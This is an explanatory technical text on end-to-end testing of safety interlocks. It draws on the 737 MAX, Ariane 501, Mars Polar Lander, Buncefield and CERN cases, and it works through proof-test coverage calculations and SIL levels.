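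Boeing's safety assessment treated pilots as the protection against unwanted MCAS movements. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the company tested that protection. Pilots flew an engineering simulator in which Boeing made the stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would. They saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt heavier forces on the control column. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. It classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

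Boeing started its 737 MAX simulator tests at the stabilizer rather than at the faulty sensor, much as LaSalle's staff had opened their breaker by hand. The tests therefore left out the warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading set off in the cockpit. These were the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

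Boeing explained that it had focused on how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, regardless of the cause. A single simulator exercise can then represent many failures that move the stabilizer in the same way, but only if the pilots' response does not depend on the cause. Here, the fault that required a quick response also gave the pilots several other problems to interpret.

In the missing test, Boeing would have fed the simulator a false angle-of-attack reading and simulated all its effects. Dana Schulze, director of the NTSB's Office of Aviation Safety, called this "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The test would have presented the alerts together, but nobody can be sure how the simulator pilots would have reacted. Pilots who expect a failure may respond more quickly than an airline crew on an ordinary flight.

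The NTSB found that three real crews all responded differently and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had the same sensor problem on a flight the day before, when the captain eventually cut off the electric stabilizer motor and landed. The crew on the accident flight countered the stabilizer movements more than 20 times without cutting off the motor. In Ethiopia, the data suggest that the crew used the cut-off switches but later turned the motor's power back on.

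The board was examining the certification process, not determining what caused the crashes, and it based these findings on preliminary accident reports. It recommended that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require Boeing to consider every alert that might accompany such a failure, and extend the requirement to other makers of large airliners. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond promptly, so other aircraft models might have the same weakness.

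### Hindsight and cost

Before the fault was known, each missing test was one of a vast number of possible tests, and it looks obvious only in hindsight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviews in a programme of that size deal successfully with thousands of potential failures, and that software errors of this type are hard to find. It is therefore fairer to ask whether a general rule could have led engineers to the missing test even if they did not suspect the particular fault.

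Such rules are easy to state for the spacecraft. Engineers can repeat a test after correcting its set-up without knowing that a leg might send false signals. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board would allow a simulator to replace real equipment only after a careful check that earlier tests had covered everything the simulator left out. That check would have shown that nobody had tested the inertial unit on an Ariane 5 trajectory. JPL recommended testing changes of mission phase with the settings that would apply at the start of the new phase.

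A list of possible failures can also guide testing, but listing a failure is not enough. In the weeks before Mars Polar Lander arrived, more than 50 senior specialists analysed what might go wrong with its landing. JPL records that their analysis included a premature touchdown signal, which was probably the fatal fault. The contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described the software's design and testing, and the specialists were satisfied with this account of how the software was meant to behave.

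For the 737 MAX, the methods were less mature. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Simulating the right alerts would have been a large improvement, but Boeing would still have had to decide how many crews to test and how quickly they needed to react.

Cost is a more serious objection to integrated tests. Mars Polar Lander travelled with two small probes, called Deep Space 2, that were meant to survive hitting the ground at about 200 metres a second. The original plan included a high-impact test of the complete probe. JPL and NASA managers accepted the risk of dropping it because of cost and schedule, and both probes were lost. Their loss does not prove that the test would have saved them, because JPL found four plausible causes and could not choose between them.

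The lander was also under severe financial pressure, with a target cost about half that of the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission. JPL concluded that the project's constraints had been unrealistic but warned against rejecting all of its money-saving methods. Requiring every test to use the complete system could take money away from work that would find more faults.

Several of the missing tests would have added fairly little work or expense. Technicians who were already at the lander, pushing on its footpads, could have repeated the leg deployment. The receiver test mainly required the testers not to send a command. For Ariane 5, a moving table that reproduced the rocket's rotation would have been quite expensive, but the project had first chosen a cheaper method and then abandoned it. The extra work and expense of a more complete test depend heavily on what the project has already built.

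### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Ariane 5's inertial unit had a wrong requirement, like the fuel tank whose trip height came from another tank's documents. The unit's specification called for the processor to shut down after any software exception, an error that interrupts normal processing. This requirement was meant for random hardware faults, for which switching to the second unit made sense. A tester could have caused an exception, watched the unit report the failure and shut down, and recorded a pass. The test would have revealed the danger only if it had also checked that the rocket stayed on course.

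The safety researcher Nancy Leveson distinguishes component reliability from system safety. Building on her work, *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata* (Chen and Motet, 2009) defines reliability as a component's ability to meet its specified requirements, and safety as the absence of accidents. A component can therefore be perfectly reliable and still contribute to an accident if its requirements are wrong for the system around it.

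In one example, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a chemical reactor in England and of cooling water to the reactor's condenser. The designers had specified that if anything in the plant became abnormal, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every setting it controlled unchanged. One day, the computer had added catalyst and was just starting to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As specified, it held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the reactor's contents escaped into the air.

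A more reliable gearbox sensor or computer would not have prevented this. An end-to-end test that signalled low oil and checked for an alarm and unchanged settings would not have prevented it either, because both occurred. Chen and Motet propose a constraint on the order of events, requiring cooling water to increase after every addition of catalyst. A test based on that constraint would check the water flow after an alarm at the worst moment, and the original design would fail it.

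Chen and Motet also count Ariane 501 as an accident among components that met their requirements. This is fair by their definition, since the inertial unit shut down as specified. An engineer could just as reasonably call the unprotected conversion a defect in that unit, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to errors in both the unit's specification and its design. Whether an accident counts as a component failure or an unsafe interaction therefore depends partly on the component's specification.

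Component tests are still necessary despite this distinction. The supplier could have found Ariane 5's fault by testing one unit with the right signals. JPL likewise concluded that testing the touchdown software alone would have caught the lander's fault if the software's requirements had included protection against the false signals. In both cases the testers lacked information from elsewhere in the system, such as the new rocket's trajectory or how a leg behaved as it unfolded. A complete system test is valuable partly because it can expose components to conditions that nobody thought to write down.

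Engineers also need evidence about the parts to work out why a whole system failed. Investigators recovered both of Ariane 5's inertial units, and the contents of their memory helped identify the conversion that had overflowed. For Mars Polar Lander, engineers could examine the code and deploy the legs of a similar spacecraft. The 2001 project fixed the fault by adding one line to clear the flag. The Deep Space 2 probes sent back no data, and no complete probe had been tested, so the review board could not establish which part had failed.

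## How is an interlock tested from its sensor to its final action?

Engineers start testing the fuel tank's trip on paper. They draw up a cause-and-effect table, which lists the conditions that may arise and the action that should follow each one. A short version for the tank might look like this:

| Cause | Inlet valve | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel reaches 19.92 m | Closes | Trip alarm |
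| Sensor's signal disappears | Closes | Fault alarm |
| Operator presses the stop button | Closes | No alarm |
| Fuel reaches 19.92 m while the sensor is bypassed | Stays open | Bypass alarm |

Every cell gives the tester a result to check, including the cells where nothing should happen. Green and Bell (2017) say in *Proof Testing* that the procedure should also state the value at which the function should act, the tolerance on that value and how long the function should take.

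During its life the trip then goes through four kinds of test, each with its own mixture of real and simulated parts.

| Test | Real | Simulated | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance | Logic unit and its program | Sensor and valve | Site wiring, sensor, valve |
| Site acceptance | All installed parts | The rise of fuel to 19.92 m, and often the flow | Closing against full flow, effects of age |
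| Proof test | Installed parts after months or years of use | Usually the same as on site | Whatever the procedure skips, and the state of the trip afterwards |
| Retest after a change | The changed part and its neighbours | Depends on the change | Effects on parts that nobody retested |

### Four tests in the life of the trip

At the factory acceptance test, the logic unit sits on a bench with a current source in place of the sensor and a lamp or meter in place of the valve. Goteti explains that holding this test early leaves time to correct errors before the tests on site. The test can reveal an output card rated for the wrong voltage, or a program that trips on either of two sensors when the specification calls for two out of three.

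A bench test can also miss a mismatch with equipment that is not on the bench. Suppose the program is set up for a level transmitter that measures 0 to 20 m. The tester injects 19.9 milliamps, the program reads 19.92 m, and the output changes as it should. But the transmitter the plant bought measures 0 to 25 m. On the tank, fuel at 19.92 m produces only 16.7 milliamps, which the program reads as 15.9 m, so the valve stays open and the tank overflows.

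The site acceptance test is the first chance to catch this mistake, provided that the tester operates the sensor with liquid instead of injecting a current. Goteti also wants testers to reset the function after a trip, bypass its inputs and simulate failed inputs. If the tank has three upper sensors and any two can trip the valve, the designers have to decide whether, with one bypassed, either remaining sensor can trip it alone or both are needed. If both are needed, one dead sensor disables the trip, so the tester needs to check which rule the program follows.

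Acceptance tests are mainly meant to find mistakes in design and installation. A proof test repeats many of the same steps to find what has gone wrong since. Technicians should therefore record how they found each part before they clean, adjust or exercise it. The trade magazine Control Global's guide to testing safety functions, *How to develop SIF proof tests*, recommends moving the valve through its full travel at least five times. The first closure is the most informative, because a valve that sticks once and then moves freely would have failed a real demand.

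Green and Bell want the record to include whether the function would have worked when needed, not only a pass or fail. If a later calibration shows that the test instrument was faulty, they want staff to recheck the plant equipment tested with it.

After a repair or modification, engineers have to decide how much of the test to repeat. Goteti recommends a complete functional test of every safety function after a change to the logic unit's firmware or program, because the change may have affected functions that nobody meant to alter. Control Global warns that undocumented and unauthorised software changes can also occur, and suggests comparing the running program with its latest backup. A replacement transmitter could bring back the 25 m range, so the retest should start with liquid at the new sensor and continue until it overlaps a test that the replacement has not affected.

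### Drawing an overlap map

Like Detroit Edison at Fermi 2, the tank's staff can draw the whole chain and mark where each test starts and stops. Suppose they have three tests:

- **Test A:** a technician wets the sensor and reads the level on the logic unit's screen.
- **Test B:** a control engineer injects a current at the unit's input terminals and measures the voltage at its output terminals.
- **Test C:** a fitter cuts the power at the solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that releases the air holding the inlet valve open, and watches the inlet valve close.

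| Part of the chain | Test | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A | Instrument technicians |
| Cable from sensor to logic unit | A | Instrument technicians |
| Input card | A and B | Control engineers |
| Trip condition in the program | B | Control engineers |
| Output card | B | Control engineers |
| Cable from logic unit to solenoid valve | None | Nobody |
| Solenoid valve and its air supply | C | Fitters |
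| Inlet valve | C | Fitters |
| End of flow into the tank | None | Nobody |

All three tests would pass even if the cable from the logic unit ran to another tank's valve. Starting test C with a trip command from the program would catch this error and make the test overlap with B at the output card. The last row needs a separate check, because a worn valve can reach its closed position and still leak.

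The right-hand column is there because two groups of staff can leave a gap between them, as happened at Fermi 2. Each junction needs one named owner who can change the tests on both sides.

If the tank has two upper sensors, each needs its own line on the map and a test that operates it alone. The second valve and every control that the operators believe they have also need their own lines. The screens at Buncefield showed a red emergency stop button for closing all the tank side valves. The Competent Authority found that nobody had ever connected it, the maintenance contractor had never tested it, and a number of supervisors did not know this.

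### Response time and the valve

According to a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2023), a safeguard must respond quickly enough to avoid the event it is meant to prevent. The tank's two-minute limit must also allow for a failure of the first valve. Suppose that if the first valve has not closed 45 seconds after the sensor's signal, an alarm sounds, and that the second valve takes 35 seconds to close. The operator then has 40 seconds to notice the alarm and act. If the second valve slows to 60 seconds, the operator has only 15 seconds. Testing the first valve alone would not reveal this, so each part needs its own time limit within the overall one.

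The two minutes start when the sensor's signal changes, which may be after fuel reaches the sensor. At 4 cm a minute, a sensor that responds 15 seconds late uses up 1 cm of the 8 cm margin. Timing the test from when fuel reaches the sensor would include this delay.

The time available to respond can also shrink. Shortly before the explosion at Buncefield, the flow in the pipeline supplying the tank rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. This increased the volume delivered in two minutes from about 18 to 30 m³. Engineers should check that the measured response time is short enough for the fastest flow the pipeline can deliver, not the usual one.

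Proof tests tend to underestimate how long a safety valve will take to move in a real emergency. Plants test most safety valves during a shutdown, with no pressure difference across them, which Control Global describes as the least demanding condition. Warm weather also makes the valve easier to move by reducing friction. Air pressure affects the timing of a valve that closes by spring. The air compresses the spring while holding the valve open, so low air pressure leaves the spring with less force to close it.

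Engineers compensate by fitting a stronger actuator and by comparing each closing time with earlier ones. A valve that closed in 30 seconds when new, 34 at the last test and 39 today passes a 40-second limit but has little reserve for closing against full flow.

A partial-stroke test moves the valve by only 10 to 20% of its travel, so the plant can keep running. It shows that the valve is not stuck, but not that it will close fully, seal tightly or finish on time. Control Global warns that designers often count on partial-stroke tests that operating staff later decline to perform.

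### Restoring the trip, and what happened at Buncefield

To test the sensor while fuel is flowing, technicians usually bypass the trip so that the test does not close the valve. IEC 61511 requires other measures to keep the plant safe in the meantime, such as a person who watches the level and can stop the transfer. Afterwards someone has to remove the bypass, reconnect any wires and return every lever to its place. The test will not reveal a mistake in this work unless the procedure includes a check after restoration.

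Petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at Buncefield on the night of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the level gauge stuck while the tank kept filling, so none of the gauge's three alarms could sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it did not respond. Petrol began to overflow by 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, and the fire lasted five days.

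The switch had a weight hanging inside the tank. When the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet moved up and operated the electrical contacts. A technician could imitate this by raising a lever on the outside, which set off the alarm circuit. Returning the lever to horizontal left the switch ready to detect the lid. Lowering the lever below horizontal, a position useful only for switches that detect low levels, disabled the switch on Tank 912.

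A padlock should have held the lever horizontal. The switch's supplier, TAV Engineering, did not make this clear to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After the periodic tests, the testers left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

The lever test could pass every time even with this fault. A technician who found the lever down would raise it, set off the alarm, and let the lever drop again. The lever bypassed the weight and the lid, so the test began partway along the chain. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in 2006, warned other sites that such a switch could seem to work normally in a test but be inoperative in service. Lifting the weight with the lever at rest would have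 exposed the fault, as would having a second person check that the lever was horizontal and locked.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The previous high-level switch was known to be broken by early April 2004, but the tank stayed in use and a replacement switch did not arrive until July. The site's safety report required a formal assessment when replacing critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for the new switch. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), maintenance tests showed the switch working, while operating staff said it did not work. HSE's *Buncefield response* reports that five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

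TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The pin is a better remedy than another instruction in the procedure because it still works when a technician forgets the padlock.

### Adding energy in stages at CERN

The European physics laboratory CERN cannot test the protection of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) by letting a full beam go astray. According to *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger, 2016), one beam at the design level stores 360 megajoules, comparable to the energy of 80 kg of explosives. Sensors and equipment around the 27 km ring feed 189 inputs to a beam interlock system. If any input signals a fault, magnets steer the beam out of the ring and into a carbon block 10 m long. The delay can reach about 270 microseconds, during which the beam completes three turns.

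CERN begins testing without any beam. The magnets alone store about 10 gigajoules, so their protection must be working long before beam operation, according to *Machine Protection* (2016). Staff also check the interlocks on the collimators, pairs of movable blocks that catch stray particles. *Commissioning and Operation* (2017) reports more than 20 interlocks per collimator, which comes to over 2,000 for the ring's roughly 100 collimators.

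Even this stage can be dangerous. During tests of the magnets' power circuits in September 2008, a defective soldered joint caused an electric arc that damaged about 700 m of the accelerator. CERN had to repair or replace 53 magnets. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, notes that the resulting helium flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis.

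The next tests use at most three bunches of protons, less than a thousandth of the full intensity. In a loss map, operators widen the beam until particles hit the collimators, and monitors around the ring show whether the losses occur in the right places. Operators also imitate a badly timed dump. The magnets that eject the beam normally switch on during a 3-microsecond gap between particles. For the test, operators turn off the radio-frequency system that keeps the protons bunched, wait for some to drift into the gap, and trigger a dump. The pattern of losses shows whether the protective absorbers are correctly aligned.

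Operators at CERN can bypass, or "mask", some interlocks while the beam is weak. The designers preferred this to raising the trip thresholds temporarily, because someone might make a mistake when restoring them. The system allows a mask only while the beam's measured intensity and energy are too low to damage equipment. The protection therefore does not depend on anyone remembering to remove the mask, except during certain tests for which an expert can relax this limit.

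CERN then raises the intensity in steps, with a panel setting the conditions for each increase. In 2010 it ran for four weeks at 1 to 2 megajoules and held an external review before going above 10 megajoules. In 2011 it took 11 steps and about nine weeks to climb past 100 megajoules. In 2012, with more experience, it needed seven steps and two weeks.

Specks of dust falling into intense beams caused sudden losses that had not appeared with the weak beams. These losses surprised the operators and triggered about 20 dumps a year between 2010 and 2012. The protection worked, and no failure with beam loss damaged a component in that period, when the stored energy reached 140 megajoules.

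CERN also uses each real dump as a test. Software checks the dump system's signals and the path of the beam, and if anything is wrong the machine stays off until an expert has verified the system. A weakness, which Wenninger acknowledges, is that the expert responsible for a system, rather than an independent person, generally carries out its commissioning tests.

### Full tests or overlapping segments

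The objections to frequent full tests are mostly practical. Chemical Engineering describes a comprehensive test as manual work that requires several technicians in the field and another person in the control room. Raising the fuel level to the sensor can take the tank out of service for a long time. On a running plant, a full test of the trip stops production, and repeated closures add wear to the valves.

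The risk of a spill also rules out some full tests. The instrument maker Endress+Hauser reports that the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for overfill prevention prohibits raising the liquid to an unsafe level for a test. Technicians can instead remove the sensor and wet it with the same liquid in a separate vessel. This avoids a spill but does not check the sensor's height in the tank, and the technicians must then reinstall the sensor correctly.

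US nuclear plants rely heavily on testing safety systems one segment at a time. *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics* (Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues, 2023) lists five such tests for a reactor protection system. Operators check for gross sensor failures, and staff test that each measuring channel works, calibrate it, test the voting logic, and finally test the breakers, relays and alarms. Testing in segments lets staff test most of the system without shutting down the reactor.

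Testing an interlock in segments can leave a gap for years if the people who wrote the tests misunderstood the circuit, as happened at Fermi 2. A full test exercises the junctions between segments even if they did, although it can still miss a dead sensor beside a working one. Control Global recommends a full test at the start and during major shutdowns, with overlapping partial tests in between, which seems sensible. Crossed wires and wrong ranges are usually present from the first day, so the initial full test is the hardest to justify skipping. Later tests are mostly for finding wear and damage, which partial tests can detect if they cover every part.

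Engineers can sometimes get close to a full test without the danger. They could fit a small chamber around the tank's sensor at its normal height, fill the chamber with fuel during a slow transfer into the half-empty tank, and check that the transfer stops. This would test every step from the sensor getting wet to the flow stopping, but not whether the valve can stop fuel at full rate.

### What self-diagnostics can replace

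Digital equipment can check itself far more often than technicians can test it. In Goteti's worked example, a logic unit fails dangerously about once in 900 years of operation, and its diagnostics detect 99% of those failures. With ten years between manual tests, his formula gives an average chance of about 1 in 18,000 that the unit will fail on demand. Without the diagnostics, the chance would be about 1 in 180, a hundred times higher. Goteti's printed result is double the 1 in 18,000, apparently because he left out the final division by two, but this doesn't affect the ratio.

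This is a good reason to spend less time manually testing the electronics inside the logic unit, but not to spend less time testing the valve. Even in the logic unit, the diagnostics may not detect a loose system cable before it fails, or a firmware fault that the manufacturer discovers only later.

The system's response to a detected failure also needs its own end-to-end test. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, argues that a detected dangerous failure should bring the system to a safe state, and that designers should plan from the start how to inform the people who can fix it. On the tank, a technician can disconnect the sensor and check that the fault alarm sounds and the valve closes, as the second row of the cause-and-effect table requires. Control Global recommends testing such diagnostics but points out that users typically cannot verify the ones built into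 a device. For these, users have to trust the manufacturer's analysis.

The LHC tests its beam loss monitors automatically. At least once a day, or after the next beam dump if a beam is still circulating, the system varies the monitors' high-voltage supply and checks that their signals change. A dead channel shows no change. The test provokes a response instead of relying on an abnormal reading to reveal a fault, but it does not show that a lost proton would produce the right reading.

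Muhlheim and colleagues have been studying how US nuclear plants could use self-diagnostics to lengthen the interval between manual tests. In the most cautious of their three approaches, the plant justifies a longer interval without relying on the diagnostics and uses them only to monitor for problems afterwards. In a less cautious approach, engineers include the diagnostics in the risk calculation for failures that staff can detect and repair in time. If neither works, engineers split a test procedure and extend the interval only for selected functions. Splitting creates new boundaries between tests, so engineers would have to redraw the overlap map. The researchers say self-diagnostics cannot eliminate all of the current tests. At the time of the report, they were still evaluating the method with one plant operator's data.

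Manufacturers now offer remote tests for fuel tanks, so workers don't have to climb to the sensor. Emerson's *Streamlining Overfill Proof-Testing* (2026) promotes a vibrating-fork detector with a built-in test for overfill protection. The company calls this test a partial proof test. A site that uses it still has to check that the inlet valve closes and, from time to time, that liquid at the fork sets off the trip.

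## How much protection is lost when a test covers only part of the function?

A partial proof test, such as a remote test of a level detector, leaves some failures hidden until a fuller test reveals them or the tank overfills. Engineers can estimate the lost protection by first assuming a perfect test, then working out what changes when the test misses some failures.

### The average over one test interval

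Suppose a device develops dangerous undetected failures at a constant rate λ. Technicians test it completely at intervals of T and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is zero. After a time t it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in almost a straight line to λT, then drops back to zero at the next test. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), guidance from an industry group, averages this sawtooth over one interval to get the average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg:

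```
PFDavg = (1/T) × ∫ λt dt  (from 0 to T)  =  λT / 2
```

On average, a failure occurs halfway through the interval and stays hidden for the other half. The formula ignores repair time.

With one failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), PFDavg is 0.0044, or about 1 in 230. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, note that this is also the average fraction of time the function is down. Here that is an average of 38 hours a year, at unknown times.

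The IEC standards group such results into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Green and Bell give the ranges for functions that a plant seldom needs:

| Level | PFDavg | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

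At 0.0044, the device is in the range for SIL 2. To qualify for that level, a function must also meet the standards' requirements for redundancy and for avoiding design errors.

### What the untested tenth adds

Proof test coverage, C, is the fraction of the dangerous undetected failure rate that a test can reveal. Each test resets the share C to zero. The remaining share, 1 − C, keeps accumulating until someone overhauls or replaces the equipment at the end of its life, L. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, add the two averages:

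```
PFDavg ≈ C × λT/2  +  (1 − C) × λL/2
```

For the same device, with yearly tests and a 20-year life, the results are:

| Coverage | Tested share | Untested share | PFDavg | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 0.0043 | 0.0009 | 0.0052 | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 0.0039 | 0.0088 | 0.0127 | SIL 1 |
| 50% | 0.0022 | 0.0438 | 0.0460 | SIL 1 |

At 90% coverage, the untested tenth contributes more than twice as much to the probability of failure on demand as the tested nine-tenths. Failures in the untested part are one-ninth as frequent, but each stays hidden for ten years on average instead of six months. Coverage would have to exceed about 93% to keep this device within SIL 2.

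William Goble of the safety consultancy exida made the same point in 2013, writing that the difference between perfect coverage and "a very good 90%" could change the result by a whole SIL. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, still describes coverage as often misunderstood or overlooked.

Protection declines steadily over the 20 years, which the overall average does not show. In the first year, the device's PFDavg is 0.0044, the same as with a perfect test. The figure for a single year exceeds 0.01 by the eighth year and reaches 0.021 by the twentieth, though the yearly test records could look equally good throughout.

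Repeating a partial test more often helps little. Monthly tests at 90% coverage would lower the 20-year average only to 0.0091. Keeping the yearly tests and adding one complete test after ten years would lower it to 0.0083, with far less work. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows the same limit for a valve that a plant can close fully only every four years. In its illustrative figures, partial-stroke tests every three months cut the valve's PFDavg from 0.032 to 0.015. Testing every hour would not lower it below 0.014, because partial strokes cannot reveal every failure.

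The longer a failure stays hidden, the more likely it also is that a real demand will occur before the failure is found. Control Global's *SIS* notes that equipment may stay in service for longer than the usual time between demands. If the tank needs its trip once in ten years, the plant should expect two demands during a 20-year life. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the interval between full tests should be far below 1. With no full test in those 20 years, the result is 2.

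### Adding the sensor, logic unit and valve

Because any one part can disable the tank's trip, engineers can simply add the parts' probabilities, as long as these are small:

```
PFDavg (function) ≈ PFDavg (sensor) + PFDavg (logic unit) + PFDavg (valve)
```

*Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), which draws mainly on Norwegian oil and gas sites, gives a rate of 1.9 dangerous undetected failures per million hours for level transmitters. With perfect yearly tests, a level transmitter used as the sensor has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0083. Goteti's logic unit adds only about 0.00006, and the valve adds 0.0088 if it fails twice per million hours. The total is about 0.017, which is SIL 1, even though the sensor and the valve are each within the SIL 2 range and the logic unit is within SIL 4.

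This sum leaves out the cable from the logic unit to the solenoid valve, which no test on the overlap map covers. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that it can never fail. Suppose its connections fail only once per ten million hours, a twentieth as often as the valve. Because nobody tests them for 20 years, they add 0.0088, as much as the valve does, and the total rises to 0.026.

Improving another part of the function can hide the problem. The plant might fit a second level sensor so that either one can trip the valve. Ottermo and colleagues estimate that about 10% of sensor failures would disable both sensors at once, so the sensor term falls from 0.0083 to about 0.0009. The sum is then 0.0097 without the cable, which is just inside SIL 2, but 0.018 with the cable, which is still in SIL 1.

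### Faults that were there from the first day

The formula describes random hardware failures, which arise as equipment wears or degrades. A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design, installation, operation or maintenance. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) gives examples such as a valve installed the wrong way round and a program error introduced during an update.

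If an electrician connected the tank's cable to a neighbouring tank's valve, the trip has never worked. Its probability of failure on demand has been 1 since the first day, whatever value the calculation gives. Multiplying a failure rate by a time cannot represent this fault, because it did not develop over time.

According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a test is perfect only if it introduces no new faults and its conditions match those of a real demand. At Buncefield, a lever test disabled the switch, but an analyst using the formula would have reset the switch's chance of failure to zero that day.

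IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate only the contribution from random failures, with a partial exception for faults that disable several channels at once. It deals with other systematic failures through rules for designing, checking and managing the system. Hauge and colleagues consider this understandable, since such failures are hard to predict and depend on the site. But they argue that engineers should estimate them anyway, because systematic failures can account for most of the total. They also report that manufacturers often claim failure rates at least ten times lower than plants have experienced, partly because they leave out failures they attribute to the user.

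Hauge and colleagues' method accounts for failures that tests miss by adding a fixed probability of "test independent failure". If 1 in 200 functions had a wiring error that the routine test could not reveal, an analyst would add 0.005 to each function's failure probability, however often the plant tested it. A defensible value for that fraction is hard to find, because failure databases often omit installation errors that plants discover in the first months and cannot include errors that nobody has discovered.

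### Where coverage figures come from

Analysts usually estimate coverage by listing the ways a device can fail, giving each a weight and judging whether the test would reveal it. Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example for a partial-stroke test:

| Failure of the valve | Share of dangerous failures | Chance that the test reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% | 32% |
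| Starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Moves too slowly | 24% | 70% | 17% |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 65%. Rausand and Lundteigen then allow for misleading test results with a ten-question checklist, in which a "no" answer still earns half the credit. In their example, the checklist gives a factor of 0.89, which lowers the coverage to 58%. The shares come from offshore failure data combined with expert judgement, while the chances of detection are based on judgement. If another expert put the chance of noticing a slow valve at 30% instead of 70%, coverage would fall to 49%.

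Coverage depends heavily on where in the chain a test begins. Green and Bell compare two tests of the same pressure transmitter. Coverage is 50% if a technician uses a handheld device to command the transmitter's output current, and 99% if the technician applies real pressure. In the 20-year example above, the result is 0.046 with 50% coverage and 0.0052 with 99%.

Tests with better coverage may be more disruptive. *Ensuring safety compliance with optimized proof testing*, by three Emerson employees in PI Process Instrumentation, gives figures for a flow meter. Checking its outputs, alarms and settings covers 50 to 60% of the dangerous undetected failures. Additional electronic checks raise this to just over 90% with the meter still in the pipe. To reach about 99%, technicians must remove the meter and calibrate it against a reference standard.

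Valve Magazine's *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?* puts the coverage of a full-stroke valve test at about 70%, or much less if the valve also has to seal tightly. In the article, Loren Stewart of exida calculates the risk reduction from a high-level trip over 25 years. Assuming perfect tests overstated it by a factor of 8.5, compared with assuming coverage of 90% for the sensor and 70% for the valve. The calculation with imperfect tests also assumed less than ideal maintenance and testing on a running plant, so coverage was not the only difference. It could still explain most of the gap, because a valve tested yearly with 70% coverage has 8.2 times the PFDavg over 25 years that it would have with perfect yearly tests.

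Stewart warns against using proof test coverage to compare products. Suppose a device has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. If its own diagnostics detect 10 and a proof test finds 72 of the remaining 90, the test's coverage is 80% and 18 failures stay hidden. If better diagnostics detect 90, the same test may find only 2 of the remaining 10, which lowers its coverage to 20% but leaves only 8 failures hidden. The second device is safer, but a buyer can see this only by comparing the failures that neither method finds.

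A plant that sometimes carries out a complete test can check these judgements against its test records. Suppose partial tests have found nine failures and complete tests have found one more that the partial tests could not reveal. The obvious estimate of coverage is 90%, but with only ten failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 99.7%. Across that interval, the device's PFDavg over a 20-year life ranges from 0.005 to 0.041.

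The failure rate is uncertain too. The 61508 Association says rates for similar components can differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction, depending on where they are installed. Ottermo and colleagues base their figure for level transmitters on 57 failures in 30 million hours, which gives a fairly narrow 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.4 failures per million hours. But one site recorded 1.1 per million hours and another 5.3. The last two digits of a PFDavg of 0.0127 therefore mean little, and so does a narrow pass at the boundary between two SILs.

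### How many successful trials are enough?

Instead of calculating from failure rates, a tester can present the hazard condition many times and count the failures. If the function fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100, the tester needs enough trials that a function with p = 0.01 would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

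```
0.99ⁿ  ≤ 0.05   →   n = 299
0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05   →   n = 2,995
```

A limit of 1 in 10 requires 29 trials, and each tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a limit of 1 in 100 from 299 to 473.

This arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real demands. A technician could close the inlet valve 299 times in a week, but the last 298 closures would provide little evidence about whether the valve will move after standing open for a year. Testing it once a year would be more realistic but would take 299 years. Pooling results from many tanks is faster, but the results may not be independent, because one contractor may have made the same mistake on all of them.

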